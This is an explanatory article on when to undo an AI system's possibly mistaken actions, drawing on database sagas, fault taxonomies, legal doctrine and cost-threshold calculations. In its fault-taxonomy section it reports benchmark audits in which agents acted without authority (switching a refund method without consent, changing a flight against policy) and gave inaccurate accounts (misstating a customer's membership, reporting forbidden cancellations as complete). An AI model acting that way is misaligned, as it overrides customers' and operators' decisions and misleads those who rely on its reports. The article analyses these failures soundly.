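# Deciding when to reverse an AI system's action that may or may not have been wrong

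## Undoing an action that has already taken effect

Reversing an AI system's action means taking a second action that cancels the first or makes up for it. Companies now let AI systems freeze bank accounts, remove posts, refund customers and change database entries, often without a person approving each step. Some of these actions turn out to be wrong, and others only look doubtful afterwards. The methods for undoing them come from database engineering, where people have worked since at least the early 1980s on what to do about a change that is already in force and that others may have relied on.

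### Transactions, commits and rollbacks

A transaction is a group of operations on stored data that must take effect together or not at all. In a bank transfer, for example, the system subtracts $100 from one account and adds it to another, and it must never leave only one of those changes in place. Once every operation succeeds, the system commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent and lets other users see them. If something goes wrong before the commit, the system aborts the transaction and discards the changes, which is called a rollback.

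*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes one common way to undo a database transaction. The system keeps a log of the old and new values of everything the transaction changes, and rolls the transaction back by restoring the old values from the log. Locks keep other transactions away from the changes until the transaction is finished. A rollback can therefore restore the earlier state exactly, because no other transaction has acted on the changes it discards.

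Once a transaction has committed, only a further transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction, can alter its effects. In his example, an employer who has paid an employee too little leaves the first payment alone and makes a second one for the difference. Accountants have long followed the same rule. They add a correcting entry instead of erasing the mistaken one, so that the books remain a complete history of the business.

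Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* why a compensating transaction cannot simply write the old value back, as a rollback does. Suppose a shop has ten units of an item. One order reserves a unit, leaving nine, and then another customer's order reserves one, leaving eight. If the first order falls through and the system writes the old value of ten back, it erases the second customer's reservation. The correct compensation is to add one unit, which gives nine.

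An action can be harder to undo when another has followed it. Stonebraker and colleagues mention an employee who gets a 10% raise and then a $5 raise before someone undoes the first. If the daily wage was $100, the raises bring it to $110 and then $115. Dividing by 1.1 to cancel the percentage gives about $104.55, but the employee should have $105. The correction has to subtract the $10 that the first raise added, so someone must have recorded that amount.

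### Sagas

A transaction that lasts a second can hold its locks until it commits, but Gray pointed out that a travel agent may take days to arrange a trip, dealing separately with airlines, hotels and car rental companies. Each booking is a complete transaction for the company, which will not keep its records locked while the customer decides. If the customer then cancels, the agent has to compensate for each booking. Gray proposed that every step should return the name and details of its own compensating transaction, which the system would keep in a log until needed. If automatic compensation was impossible, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

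*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) named and defined this arrangement. A saga is a long transaction that can be split into a sequence of smaller ones, between which other users' transactions can run. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did. Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to improve speed, because long transactions hold database resources and delay the short ones behind them.

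In the usual notation, which DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* also follows, the steps are T1, T2, …, Tn, and each step Ti has a compensating transaction Ci. A successful saga runs

T1, T2, …, Tn.

If the first j steps commit and the next one fails, the saga runs

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Cn never appears in the second sequence because the saga has succeeded once Tn commits. It is useful only when somebody wants to cancel an operation that finished normally, which is also the usual situation when an AI system's completed action comes under suspicion.

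A trip booking shows the procedure at work. Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* poses the case in which the flight and hotel reservations succeed and the car rental fails:

1. T1 reserves the flight. The airline commits the reservation, and the booking system stores the reference number along with the instruction for cancelling it (C1).
2. T2 reserves the hotel room, and the system stores C2 in the same way.
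3. T3 asks for a car, and the rental company returns an error. The system may try again in case the fault is temporary.
4. If the error persists, the system runs C2, which cancels the room, and then C1, which cancels the flight.

C3 does not run, because there is no car to give back. The customer ends up with no bookings and may lose some money. If the flight cost $400 and the airline keeps $50 of any cancelled fare, C1 returns $350.

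Current engineering guidance is less strict than this scheme. According to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, steps need not be undone in exact reverse order, and some can be undone in parallel. A failed step also does not always require undoing the rest. If a customer has three flights and cannot get the intended hotel, Microsoft recommends offering a different hotel and letting the customer decide whether to cancel. The same reasoning would apply to the missing car, which most travellers could replace with a train or a taxi.

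The compensation can fail too. The airline's system may be down when C1 runs, so the booking system has to keep trying, and its cancellation command must be idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether it arrives once or five times. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) treats completion as part of the definition of compensation. A system can abort an ordinary transaction, but once it has decided to compensate, it must complete the compensation. Software frameworks for AI agents now automate parts of this process.

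### How far an action can be undone

Some actions have no lasting effect once they are undone. If an AI system marks a customer record as suspicious and a clerk clears the mark before anyone has looked at the record, the customer's situation is the same as before. Korth and colleagues include this case in their definition of compensation, which amounts to an ordinary undo when no other transaction has read the changed data.

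For other actions, a second action can repair only some of the damage. A company cannot unsend an email that a customer has read, but it can send a correction and an apology. Sometimes even a follow-up like that does little good. If a system discloses a patient's diagnosis to their employer, no later message will make the employer forget it. A leaked password is an easier case, because changing it stops further harm. The University of Washington teaching notes *Compensating Transactions* give firing a missile and cancelling a contract as examples of transactions that have no complete compensation. Gray calls an action that cannot be undone a "real" action, and one of his examples is a cash machine paying out money.

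How reversible an action is depends partly on its type and partly on what happens before it is reversed. An account freeze that lasts ten minutes at night may have no consequences. If it lasts until the morning the rent is due, the payment bounces and the landlord charges a late fee, which lifting the freeze does not cancel. Korth and colleagues point out more generally that the effects of a compensation depend on what has happened between the original transaction and the start of the compensation. With delay, actions that were easy to undo tend to become ones whose harm can only be remedied.

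Their airline example shows how this comes about. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken, and the airline has so far refused ten requests for lack of room. One customer reserves the last five seats. Another asks for three, and the airline refuses, which makes eleven refusals. The first customer then cancels. The compensating transaction subtracts five from the number of reserved seats and brings it back to 95. It does exactly what it should, and yet the outcome differs from what would have happened without the first booking:

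| | Reserved seats | Refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| First booking made, then cancelled | 95 | 11 |
| First booking never made | 98 | 10 |

Korth and colleagues use this comparison to define a strict standard for compensation. Let S be the initial state of the database. Let X(S) be the final state after running the original transaction, the transactions that relied on its results (the dependent transactions) and the compensation. Let Y(S) be the final state after some run of the dependent transactions alone. The compensation is sound if X(S) = Y(S), meaning that no direct or indirect trace of the original transaction remains.

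They prove that compensation is sound whenever its operations commute with those of the dependent transactions, meaning that the two sets of operations give the same result in either order. Additions and subtractions commute. If only 80 seats had been taken at the start, the airline would have accepted both requests, and cancelling the first would have left 83 reserved seats, the same number as if the first customer had never called. On the nearly full flight, the airline could accept the second request only if enough seats remained, and the first booking left too few. They still regard the result of cancelling the first booking as acceptable. The records are consistent and the airline can sell the five seats again, although it has lost the customer who wanted three of them.

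So compensation aims at an acceptable state, which may differ from the earlier one. What counts as acceptable is a matter of policy and can't be derived from the database. In another example from Korth and colleagues, a shopper returns goods, and the shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the order it has since placed with its supplier, and whether to keep the shopper on its mailing list.

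Designers try to limit the problem by placing irreversible steps late. Stonebraker and colleagues would put a step such as paying out cash at the end of a workflow, so that no later step can fail and require undoing it. Microsoft advises delaying irreversible steps until all critical validations have succeeded. Both rules protect against failures elsewhere in the workflow, but they help much less when every validation has passed and the irreversible step is itself the mistake.

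### Actions that are wrong without any error

All of these mechanisms need a trigger. Microsoft lists two for compensation: a later step in the same operation fails, or a client asks to cancel a completed operation. Stonebraker and colleagues explicitly assume that steps are well tested and free of bugs, so that errors show up as bad outcomes the system can recognise, such as a violated database rule or a record the step could not find.

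An AI decision can be wrong without producing any such signal. Stonebraker and colleagues expect AI agents, which so far have mostly gathered information, to start changing stored data. They suggest that an online shop might have an agent check a buyer's past purchases and judge whether the buyer returns too many. Suppose the agent confuses two customers with the same name and marks a good customer as a bad one. Its answer arrives on time and in the right format. The shop's software rejects the customer's order, as it was designed to do for bad customers, and commits the mark to the customer's record. No error message appears, so nothing triggers a compensation to undo the mark.

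Gray wanted computer systems made of "fail-fast" parts, which either work correctly or detect their own failure and do nothing. He called a system unreliable if it does the wrong thing without detecting the error. A saga in effect relies on its steps being fail-fast, but an AI system that misjudges a case and carries on is not fail-fast.

Korth and colleagues come closer to the AI case when they discuss transactions that a system has "committed erroneously". The system detected no error at the time, but reasons discovered later show that the commit was a mistake. Even then, someone knows about the mistake before the compensation begins. The evidence against an AI decision is often weaker, such as a customer's complaint or a different answer from a second model. The operator then has to consider a reversal while knowing only that the action may have been wrong. A reversal means deciding to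 run a compensating transaction against the AI system's action and carrying it out. The fault probability, q, is the probability that the action was wrong, given all the evidence so far. A saga doesn't require an estimate of q, because a reported failure is enough to start the undoing. For an AI action, q will usually lie somewhere between 0 and 1, and whether a given value justifies a reversal depends on the consequences of leaving the action in place and of undoing it.

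One source of evidence about q is a confidence score, which estimates how likely a decision is to be right. The model may generate the score directly, or engineers may compute it from the model's outputs. Scores can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of decisions with a score of 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right decisions above wrong ones.

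Suppose that an AI system has frozen 100 accounts, 80 of them rightly and 20 wrongly, and compare two ways of scoring those decisions.

| | Score for the 80 right freezes | Score for the 20 wrong freezes | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 99% | 95% | about 0.20 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping decisions by score, then averaging the gaps between each group's average score and its share of right decisions, with larger groups counting for more. For score B, ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 0.20, where 0 would be perfect. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

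Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the 20 customers who should get their accounts back. A reviewer can find all of them by starting with the lowest B scores. But anyone who takes Score B's 95% literally will expect one mistake among those 20 freezes instead of 20.

Evidence can also come from outside the score. An ensemble puts the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and compares the answers. Disagreement suggests that a decision deserves another look, but agreement is less reassuring if the models tend to make the same mistakes. An audit checks a sample of past decisions against better evidence than the AI system had at the time. For a frozen account, that evidence might be a payslip showing that the large deposit that led to the freeze was the customer's salary.

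## What makes an AI decision wrong

The fault probability q is undefined until someone decides what counts as wrong. A customer who complains about a refused refund may mean that the system misread the courier's records, or only that the result was disappointing. A misreading can justify a reversal if the records confirm it, but disappointment alone usually can't.

### Five kinds of fault

An AI system makes an execution error when it does something other than what it decided to do, and a factual error when it acts on a mistake about the facts of the case. It misapplies a rule when it has the facts right but gets the rule wrong. It acts without authority when it lacks a permission or consent that the action requires. It misreads an instruction when it sets out to do something other than what the person asked for.

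Suppose that a shop uses an AI system to handle refunds.

| Fault | Example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | The system decides to refund $40 and sends a command for $400 | Its recorded decision, set beside the command |
| Factual error | It refunds a parcel as lost, although the customer has it | The courier's delivery record |
| Misapplied rule | It accepts a return after 45 days under a 30-day policy | The policy and the purchase date |
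| Action without authority | It refunds $900, although refunds over $500 need a manager's approval | Its permissions and the approval log |
| Misread instruction | The customer asks for an exchange and gets a refund | The customer's message |

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for faults like these in runs that τ-bench, a standard test, had counted as successes. In τ-bench, AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, and are scored mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. A GPT-5 judge read the transcripts of three agents (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) and found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the successful runs, depending on the agent and the setting. The researchers then reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 124.

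Execution errors made up 19% of GPT-5's errors in those airline runs. Typically a customer confirmed a transfer or cancellation and the agent never issued the command. The remedy is to carry out the missing step, since there is no action to undo. The agent may not be at fault. In one run the simulated customer confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose command fails from one that chooses an action contradicting its own reasoning. A failed command returns an error that a saga can act on, but a contradictory action leaves only a discrepancy in the log, which an investigator can find only if the system recorded its decision before acting.

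For a factual error, the investigator compares the information the system relied on with a better source. One customer in the airline test falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up, received the answer "regular", and still described her as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human colleague. GPT-5 got full marks because the database was unchanged. Software can make some of these comparisons automatically. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that recounts the T-shirts in a product listing and checks the total against the number the agent gave the customer. In the paper's manual review of 170 failed runs, misread tool output was the root cause in 21% to 34% of them, depending on the setting. But comparing logs works only when the system's source was right. If the customer database has the wrong membership level, the investigator needs evidence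 from somewhere else.

A misapplied rule can take effect without any warning. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that many tools accept any correctly formatted command, and the policy exists only in a document the agent is supposed to follow. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable reservation and report that the task is complete. In the runs Cao and colleagues examined, Mistral changed a flight's destination although the policy forbade it, and Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that did not exist. If the rule is precise, its text is usually enough to establish this kind of fault once the facts are settled.

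An agent that acts without authority also breaks a rule, but one about who may decide. A manager could have approved the $900 refund, whereas the agent itself should have refused the 45-day return. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) treats this fault as separate from the quality of the work. The first step in its scheme for classifying failed runs is to check whether the agent used a forbidden tool. If it did, the run counts as unauthorised, whether or not the agent otherwise attempted the task.

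Misread instructions are easy to confuse with execution errors. Barke and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the agent's plan was correct. An agent that departed from a correct plan made an execution error, while an agent with a wrong plan may have misunderstood the request. Misunderstanding accounted for 15% of the 39 failed runs in their shop setting, and in another 33% the customer had not given enough information. When an instruction can be read two ways, someone has to ask the customer which one they meant, because the log doesn't show it.

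One action can contain several faults. A system that confuses two customers may then apply the returns policy correctly, but to the wrong customer. Barke and colleagues classify each run by the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, which in this example would be the factual error of confusing the customers. Three annotators who applied the paper's categories to 30 runs agreed closely (average kappa 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so people can apply such definitions consistently, at least to runs they know have failed.

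But not every violation justifies a reversal. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a perfect outcome score. One common violation was messaging the customer and issuing a command at the same time, which breaks the test's protocol but doesn't necessarily affect anyone's booking.

### Mistakes and bad luck

A decision can have none of the five faults and still turn out badly. Take a loan applicant to whom a lender's model gives a 60% chance of repaying. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $600. The expected value of lending is

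0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $600 = −$180,

so the lender refuses. This applicant would in fact have repaid. So would about 60 of every 100 like them, which means that most of the refusals look wrong by outcome. Yet if the lender approved all 100, it would earn $6,000 from those who repaid and lose $24,000 on the rest.

The lender doesn't owe this applicant a reversal, but it would if the model's 60% estimate was based on a factual error, such as another person's default on the applicant's credit file. Outcomes across a large group can also be evidence of a mistake. If 90 of 100 such applicants would have repaid, the estimate was wrong for the whole group and the lender should review the refusals, though it seldom learns what refused applicants would have done.

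The loan illustrates the main argument for judging a decision by the information available at the time, which is that anyone who judges by outcome will condemn good policies for their unlucky cases. People also tend to rate a choice more harshly once they know it ended badly, even when the result was due to chance. A reviewer who sees only the outcome may conclude that the system should have foreseen it.

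One argument for judging a decision by its outcome is that a mistake can harm the person affected even if the decision seemed reasonable. A customer whose salary is frozen can't pay the rent, however suspicious the deposit looked. Reversal is a remedy for that harm, so it can be due even if nobody was to blame. Judging a bank's decision by the information it had can also reward ignorance, because a bank that never asks for payslips will never have the information that would make its freezes unreasonable.

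English courts have dealt with both arguments. In the UK Supreme Court's *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2013), two families asked to undo arrangements that had produced unexpected tax bills. In both cases the people responsible had relied on professional advisers. The court held that trustees who follow apparently competent advice, within their powers, do not breach their duty merely because the advice turns out to be wrong, so the Futters lost. But the court set aside the other arrangement, a trust holding the damages of Derek Pitt, who had suffered severe head injuries. Mrs Pitt had falsely believed, or assumed, that the trust had no adverse tax effects, when a slightly different trust could have avoided the tax. The court found this mistake so serious that leaving the trust in place would have been unjust.

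The court distinguished a mistake from a misprediction. Mrs Pitt was wrong about something that was already true when she acted, whereas someone who expects a loan to default can only be wrong about something that has yet to happen. Sheehan (2000) likewise argues in *What is a mistake?* that a misprediction is not a mistake.

The same distinction works well for AI decisions. An action is wrong if the facts when the system acted made it faulty, even if the system could not have known them. The frozen salary is therefore a factual error, because the deposit was already a salary, and the bank should lift the freeze even if its system behaved sensibly. The refused loan is not an error. Later events may still be a good reason to end an action that was right at first, as when an investigation clears a customer whose account the bank had properly frozen. Lifting that freeze is a new decision based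 on new facts and does not mean the freeze was a mistake.

### Right results reached the wrong way

Now suppose the shop's system refuses a refund because it has confused the customer with someone who returns too many items. The customer had also missed the 30-day deadline, so a refusal was the correct outcome anyway. Cao and colleagues' audit method could miss the mix-up because, as they acknowledge, it examines an agent's behaviour and can't detect flawed reasoning behind a correct output.

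Courts face the same problem in judicial review, when they examine whether public bodies acted lawfully. A statutory provision headed *Likelihood of substantially different outcome for applicant* requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court can disregard this in cases of exceptional public interest. Under this rule, the refusal of the refund would stand. The shop should still give the customer the correct reason and remove the false mark from their record before it causes an undeserved refusal.

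It is hard to know what a proper decision would have been. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes a case in which the Home Secretary failed to consider using her discretion to let Ms Hippolyte settle in the UK outside the usual criteria. The first judge found this unlawful but refused a remedy because the outcome would very probably have been the same. The Court of Appeal overturned that refusal in 2025. Jackson writes in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* that no appeal court had reversed a refusal on this ground before. A reviewer can be confident about what the proper decision would have been when it depends on a fixed rule, such as a 30-day limit. If it would have involved discretion, someone should actually make that decision before the reviewer concludes that the error made no difference.

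An unauthorised action can also end well. In one run that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer moving to a cheaper flight asked for the refund on a certificate. The airline's software rejected the certificate, and Kimi switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The change went through and $2,580 went back to the card. The customer had originally paid with that card and, under the test's script, was happy to have the refund on it, so the run received full marks.

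The action was wrong because the customer hadn't consented to it, but they can still do so. The airline should tell the customer what happened and reverse the payment if they object, even if it thinks the gift card was the better choice. Reversing it without asking could undo something the customer wanted. For the $900 refund, the manager is the person to ask. There are some actions no one can approve afterwards, such as a government agency demanding repayment of benefits without a legal basis, and a good result can't justify leaving them in force.

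Unauthorised actions matter even when they do no harm. An airline requires consent partly because the agent can't be sure in advance what a customer will mind. If the fare difference had been a charge instead of a refund, the same switch would have taken money from the wrong place. The airline can let this payment stand and still count the switch as a fault when it decides what the agent may do in future.

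### Contested decisions

A harder case is one where an AI system removes a satirical post, and half of the human raters think the removal was wrong while the other half would have objected to leaving the post up. The system may have understood the post, known the policy and acted within its permissions.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether a moderation model is less confident on comments that people disagree about. The data came from Civil Comments, a public collection of 1.8 million online comments that records what share of raters called each one toxic. Disagreement is greatest when that share is 50%. Yadav used 142,658 comments from two samples: 119,442 from one that overrepresents disputed comments and 24,965 from a random one, with 1,749 in both.

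The model was a commercial product that Yadav does not name. It returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. It answered ten yes/no questions about each comment, covering toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity, sexual content, sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

Yadav compared two measures of uncertainty. The model's own uncertainty is

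1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is its probability that the comment is toxic. This equals 1 when p is 50%, and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. The other measure, which Yadav calls decomposition-spread, is the average entropy of the answers to the six questions about types of toxicity. The entropy of an answer with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

so a 50% answer contributes 1 to the average and a 99% answer only about 0.08. The spread is high when several of the six answers are close to 50%.

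The model gave the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 96% probability of being toxic, so its uncertainty was only 0.08. Just 59% of raters agreed that the comment was toxic. The model was less certain about particular types of toxicity, and the spread in those answers flagged the comment.

The pattern held generally when Yadav tested how well each measure identified the quarter of comments that raters disagreed on most. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, no better than chance, while the spread reached 0.75. The choice of questions mattered a good deal, and the spread over the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targeting scored only 0.52.

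Finding disputed comments is different from finding errors that carry a high penalty. In Yadav's cost model, the penalty for leaving a comment up is 5 times the share of raters who call it toxic, and the penalty for removing it is the share who don't. Sending it to a person has a penalty of 0.5. The following values come from these formulas.

| Raters calling it toxic | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Saved by sending it to a person |
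|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The last column compares human review with whichever automatic action has the lower expected loss. Leaving and removing have the same expected loss when 5p = 1 − p, or p = 1/6 (about 17%). Review reduces the loss most at that point. People disagree most at an even split, but review doesn't reduce the loss there because removal has the same expected loss as review.

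Yadav then used each measure to choose which comments to send to a person, and averaged the total cost over different amounts of review, with a lower average being better.

| Comments chosen by | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.417 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.504 |
| Decomposition-spread | 0.542 |
| Chance | 0.546 |

The model's confidence was the better guide to high-loss errors, but largely by coincidence. The model greatly overestimates toxicity. On ordinary traffic, an average of 49% of raters judged a comment toxic when the model scored it at 97%. A score of 50% corresponds to about 24% of raters, fairly close to the 17% at which the action with the lower expected loss changes. The comments the model seemed least sure about were therefore ones where the actions had similar expected losses. When Yadav corrected the probabilities and sent the comments now nearest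 to 50% for review, the loss was 0.554, worse than when choosing comments at random.

Confidence did better than the spread in 12 of the 15 cost combinations Yadav tried, including all those in which leaving a toxic comment up was at least three times as costly as removing a harmless one. It is therefore a usable shortcut for this model. An operator with corrected probabilities can instead rank comments by the expected cost of the automatic action. This did about as well (0.505) and doesn't depend on two errors coinciding.

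The spread's advantage in finding disagreement is less certain. On 435 comments that all the models in a wider comparison had scored, the advantage shrank to 0.61 against 0.56. For specialised toxicity models such as Google's Perspective, the model's own confidence worked better than the spread. On 7,599 comments from a different collection, Measuring Hate Speech, the spread scored 0.52, which Yadav attributes to a mismatch between questions about toxicity and disputes about hate speech. The study also covers only one version of one product of this type.

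Yadav compared the cheap model with 14 frontier models on 56 comments. Its AUROC for telling toxic comments from harmless ones was 0.83, against 0.84 to 0.91 for the others, and only the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored significantly higher. Yadav acknowledges that a sample this small can't establish that the other 13 are equivalent to the cheap model. The published scores measure accuracy and calibration, so they don't show whether the frontier models' confidence tracks human disagreement.

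If half of the raters call a post toxic, the chance that removing it was an error isn't necessarily 50%. The raters may have different values, or some may have missed a joke in the post, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The share of raters who call a post toxic therefore can't simply be used as q.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of a model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compared the reasons they wrote for their judgements. If the copies give similar reasons but reach opposite conclusions, that suggests a clash of values. If their reasons differ too, they may have understood the post differently or lacked context. On 1,000 items from Measuring Hate Speech, this method identified the quarter that people disagreed about most with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for one copy's stated confidence.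 The experiment only tested whether the method predicts disagreement among people, so it can't confirm what caused the disagreement in any particular case.

The remedy for a disputed decision depends on what caused the dispute. If a bank has mistaken a salary for the proceeds of fraud, a payslip can settle the question, but no vote or executive decision can change where the money came from. Similarly, raters who disagree about whether a post is satire may agree once they learn that it came from a well-known parody account. A reviewer should therefore look for missing facts first.

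If raters have the same facts and still disagree, asking another hundred people will only measure the disagreement more precisely. Someone with authority over the policy has to choose. In Yadav's cost model, human review is likewise an authoritative decision that need not recover an objective truth. The platform owes the post's author a ruling, and a reversal only if that ruling is in the author's favour.

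Whoever makes the ruling also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. With Yadav's weights, an even split favours removal, because the expected harm is 2.5 if the post stays up and 0.5 if it is removed. If wrongly removing satire were as bad as wrongly leaving abuse in place, the expected harm would be 0.5 either way. Evidence about the post can't show which set of weights is right. But once the ruling is published, a later removal that contradicts it misapplies the rule, and a reviewer can establish that by comparing the removal with the ruling.

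## Choosing between leaving, reversing and checking first

When an AI system's action may have been wrong, an operator can leave it in place, reverse it, or check first and then decide. Doctors have the same three choices when a patient may have a disease. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises a model that Pauker and Kassirer proposed in 1980, in which a doctor does nothing when the disease is unlikely enough, treats without further tests when it is likely enough, and investigates in between. The boundaries depend on the harms involved. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and needs quick action, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

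### Leaving or reversing

Suppose a bank's fraud model has frozen 10,000 accounts, 400 of them wrongly. The bank uses the following average costs per account, which are invented for illustration.

| | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal (B) | $10 | Staff time to lift the freeze and tell the customer |
| Uncorrected error (L) | $200 | Further bounced payments, late fees and distress if a wrong freeze stays |
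| Mistaken reversal (W) | $90 | Further fraud after the bank lifts a correct freeze |
| Check (r) | $5 | Asking for a payslip and reading it |

Leaving a correct freeze in place counts as zero. L excludes harm that has already happened, because none of the choices can change it.

If the bank leaves a freeze alone, the harm is L when the freeze is wrong and nothing when it is right. The expected cost of leaving is therefore

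qL.

If the bank lifts the freeze, it pays B in either case. With probability 1 − q the freeze was right, and lifting it causes further harm W. Assuming for now that lifting a wrong freeze prevents all of L, the expected cost of reversing is

B + (1 − q)W.

Reversing is the cheaper of the two when

B + (1 − q)W < qL.

Moving the terms with q to one side gives B + W < q(L + W), so the bank should prefer reversing to leaving when

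q > (B + W)/(L + W).

With the bank's figures the threshold is 100/290, or about 34%, so reversing an action can be the better choice even when the action is more likely right than wrong. The threshold would be 50% only if L were $110.

When B is greater than L, the threshold is above 100%, and reversal costs more than it saves even if the action was certainly wrong. A company that needs $10 of staff time to return a $3 overcharge is in this position. The rule compares only costs, though, and the company may still have a legal duty to return the $3.

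### How often a flagged freeze is wrong

The bank also has a detector, a second program that looks for signs that a freeze was a mistake. It flags 320 of the 400 wrong freezes and 960 of the 9,600 right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong freezes | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Right freezes | 960 | 8,640 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,280 | 8,720 | 10,000 |
| Share wrong (q) | 25% | 0.9% | 4% |

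The detector catches 80% of the wrong freezes, but the probability q that a flagged freeze is wrong is only 320/1,280, or 25%. There are 24 right freezes for every wrong one, so the 10% of right freezes that it flags amount to 960 accounts, three times the 320 wrongly frozen accounts it catches.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A flag is eight times as likely on a wrong freeze as on a right one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds that a freeze is wrong by eight, from 1:24 to 8:24. That equals 1:3, or a 25% probability.

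The base rate, which is the share of all freezes that are wrong, matters as much as the detector. If the base rate were only 1%, a flag from the same detector would raise q to about 7%. If it were 20%, a flag would raise q to 67%, well above the reversal threshold. An operator therefore needs to consider the base rate as well as the detector's accuracy when deciding what to do about a flag. Audits, confidence scores and agreement among models can all help to estimate q.

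When a flagged freeze has a 25% chance of being wrong, leaving it costs an average of 0.25 × $200 = $50, and reversing it costs $10 + 0.75 × $90 = $77.50. If the bank lifted all 1,280 flagged freezes, it would help 320 innocent customers but reopen 960 accounts that it had good reason to freeze. Reversing flagged freezes without a check would be justified only if the detector flagged fewer than 608 correct freezes while still catching the 320 wrong ones.

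### What a check is worth

A perfect check reveals whether the freeze was wrong. The bank pays r for the check, then pays B to lift the freeze if it was wrong. As long as B is less than L, the expected cost is

r + qB.

This is less than the cost of reversing when

r < (1 − q)(B + W),

because the check spares the bank every mistaken reversal. It is less than the cost of leaving when

r < q(L − B),

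because the check lets the bank prevent L at a cost of B in each wrong case. For a flagged freeze these limits are $75 and $47.50, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $47.50 for a check. A payslip costs far less than that. If the bank could only settle the matter by hiring an investigator for $60, it should leave the freeze in place.

| Cost per flagged freeze | Check costs $5 | Check costs $60 |
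|---|---|---|
| Leave | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Reverse | $77.50 | $77.50 |
| Check, then reverse if wrong | $7.50 | $62.50 |

Solving the two conditions for q gives the range in which checking is best:

r/(L − B) < q < 1 − r/(B + W).

If a check costs $5, the range runs from 2.6% to 95%. At $60 it shrinks to between 32% and 40%, and above about $65 it disappears. The range narrows toward about 34%, where leaving and reversing cost the same and the bank has most to gain from finding out whether the freeze was wrong. If a known bug has made q close to 1 for a whole class of freezes, checking each of them is a waste.

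The 8,720 unflagged freezes, at 0.9%, fall below the range. The cheapest plan is therefore to check the flagged freezes and leave the others.

| Plan for all 10,000 freezes | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| Reverse every freeze | $964,000 |
| Reverse the flagged freezes, leave the rest | $115,200 |
| Leave every freeze | $80,000 |
| Check every freeze | $54,000 |
| Check the flagged freezes, leave the rest | $25,600 |

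So a detector too weak to justify reversing any action can still cut losses by two thirds compared with leaving every action in place.

The value of a check also grows with the stakes. *Building on Quicksand* (2009), a paper on databases that keep copies of their data in several places, gives the example of a bank that clears cheques under $10,000 using only local records and consults all its copies for larger ones. If the local record is misleading for one cheque in 1,000 and the bank then loses the full amount, the expected loss from clearing a $10,000 cheque without consulting the other copies is $10. If consulting them also costs $10, then $10,000 is the right threshold.

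Sometimes an operator knows that something is wrong but not which of several actions caused it. Breese and Heckerman, in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, a paper from 1996, dealt with this problem for broken devices such as printers. If exactly one component is at fault and testing component i costs Cᵢ, the cheapest order is to test first the component with the highest pᵢ/Cᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that it is the faulty one. Say that one of three AI actions has corrupted a customer's balance:

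| Action | Probability that it is the cause | Cost of inspecting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee refund | 50% | $20 | 0.025 |
| Address merge | 30% | $5 | 0.060 |
| Currency conversion | 20% | $10 | 0.020 |

Starting with the refund, the action most likely to be wrong, gives an expected inspection cost of $24.50. Checking the merge first and then the refund lowers it to $21. The proof assumes exactly one fault, which is often reasonable for a broken printer but less so for an AI system that may have made several mistakes.

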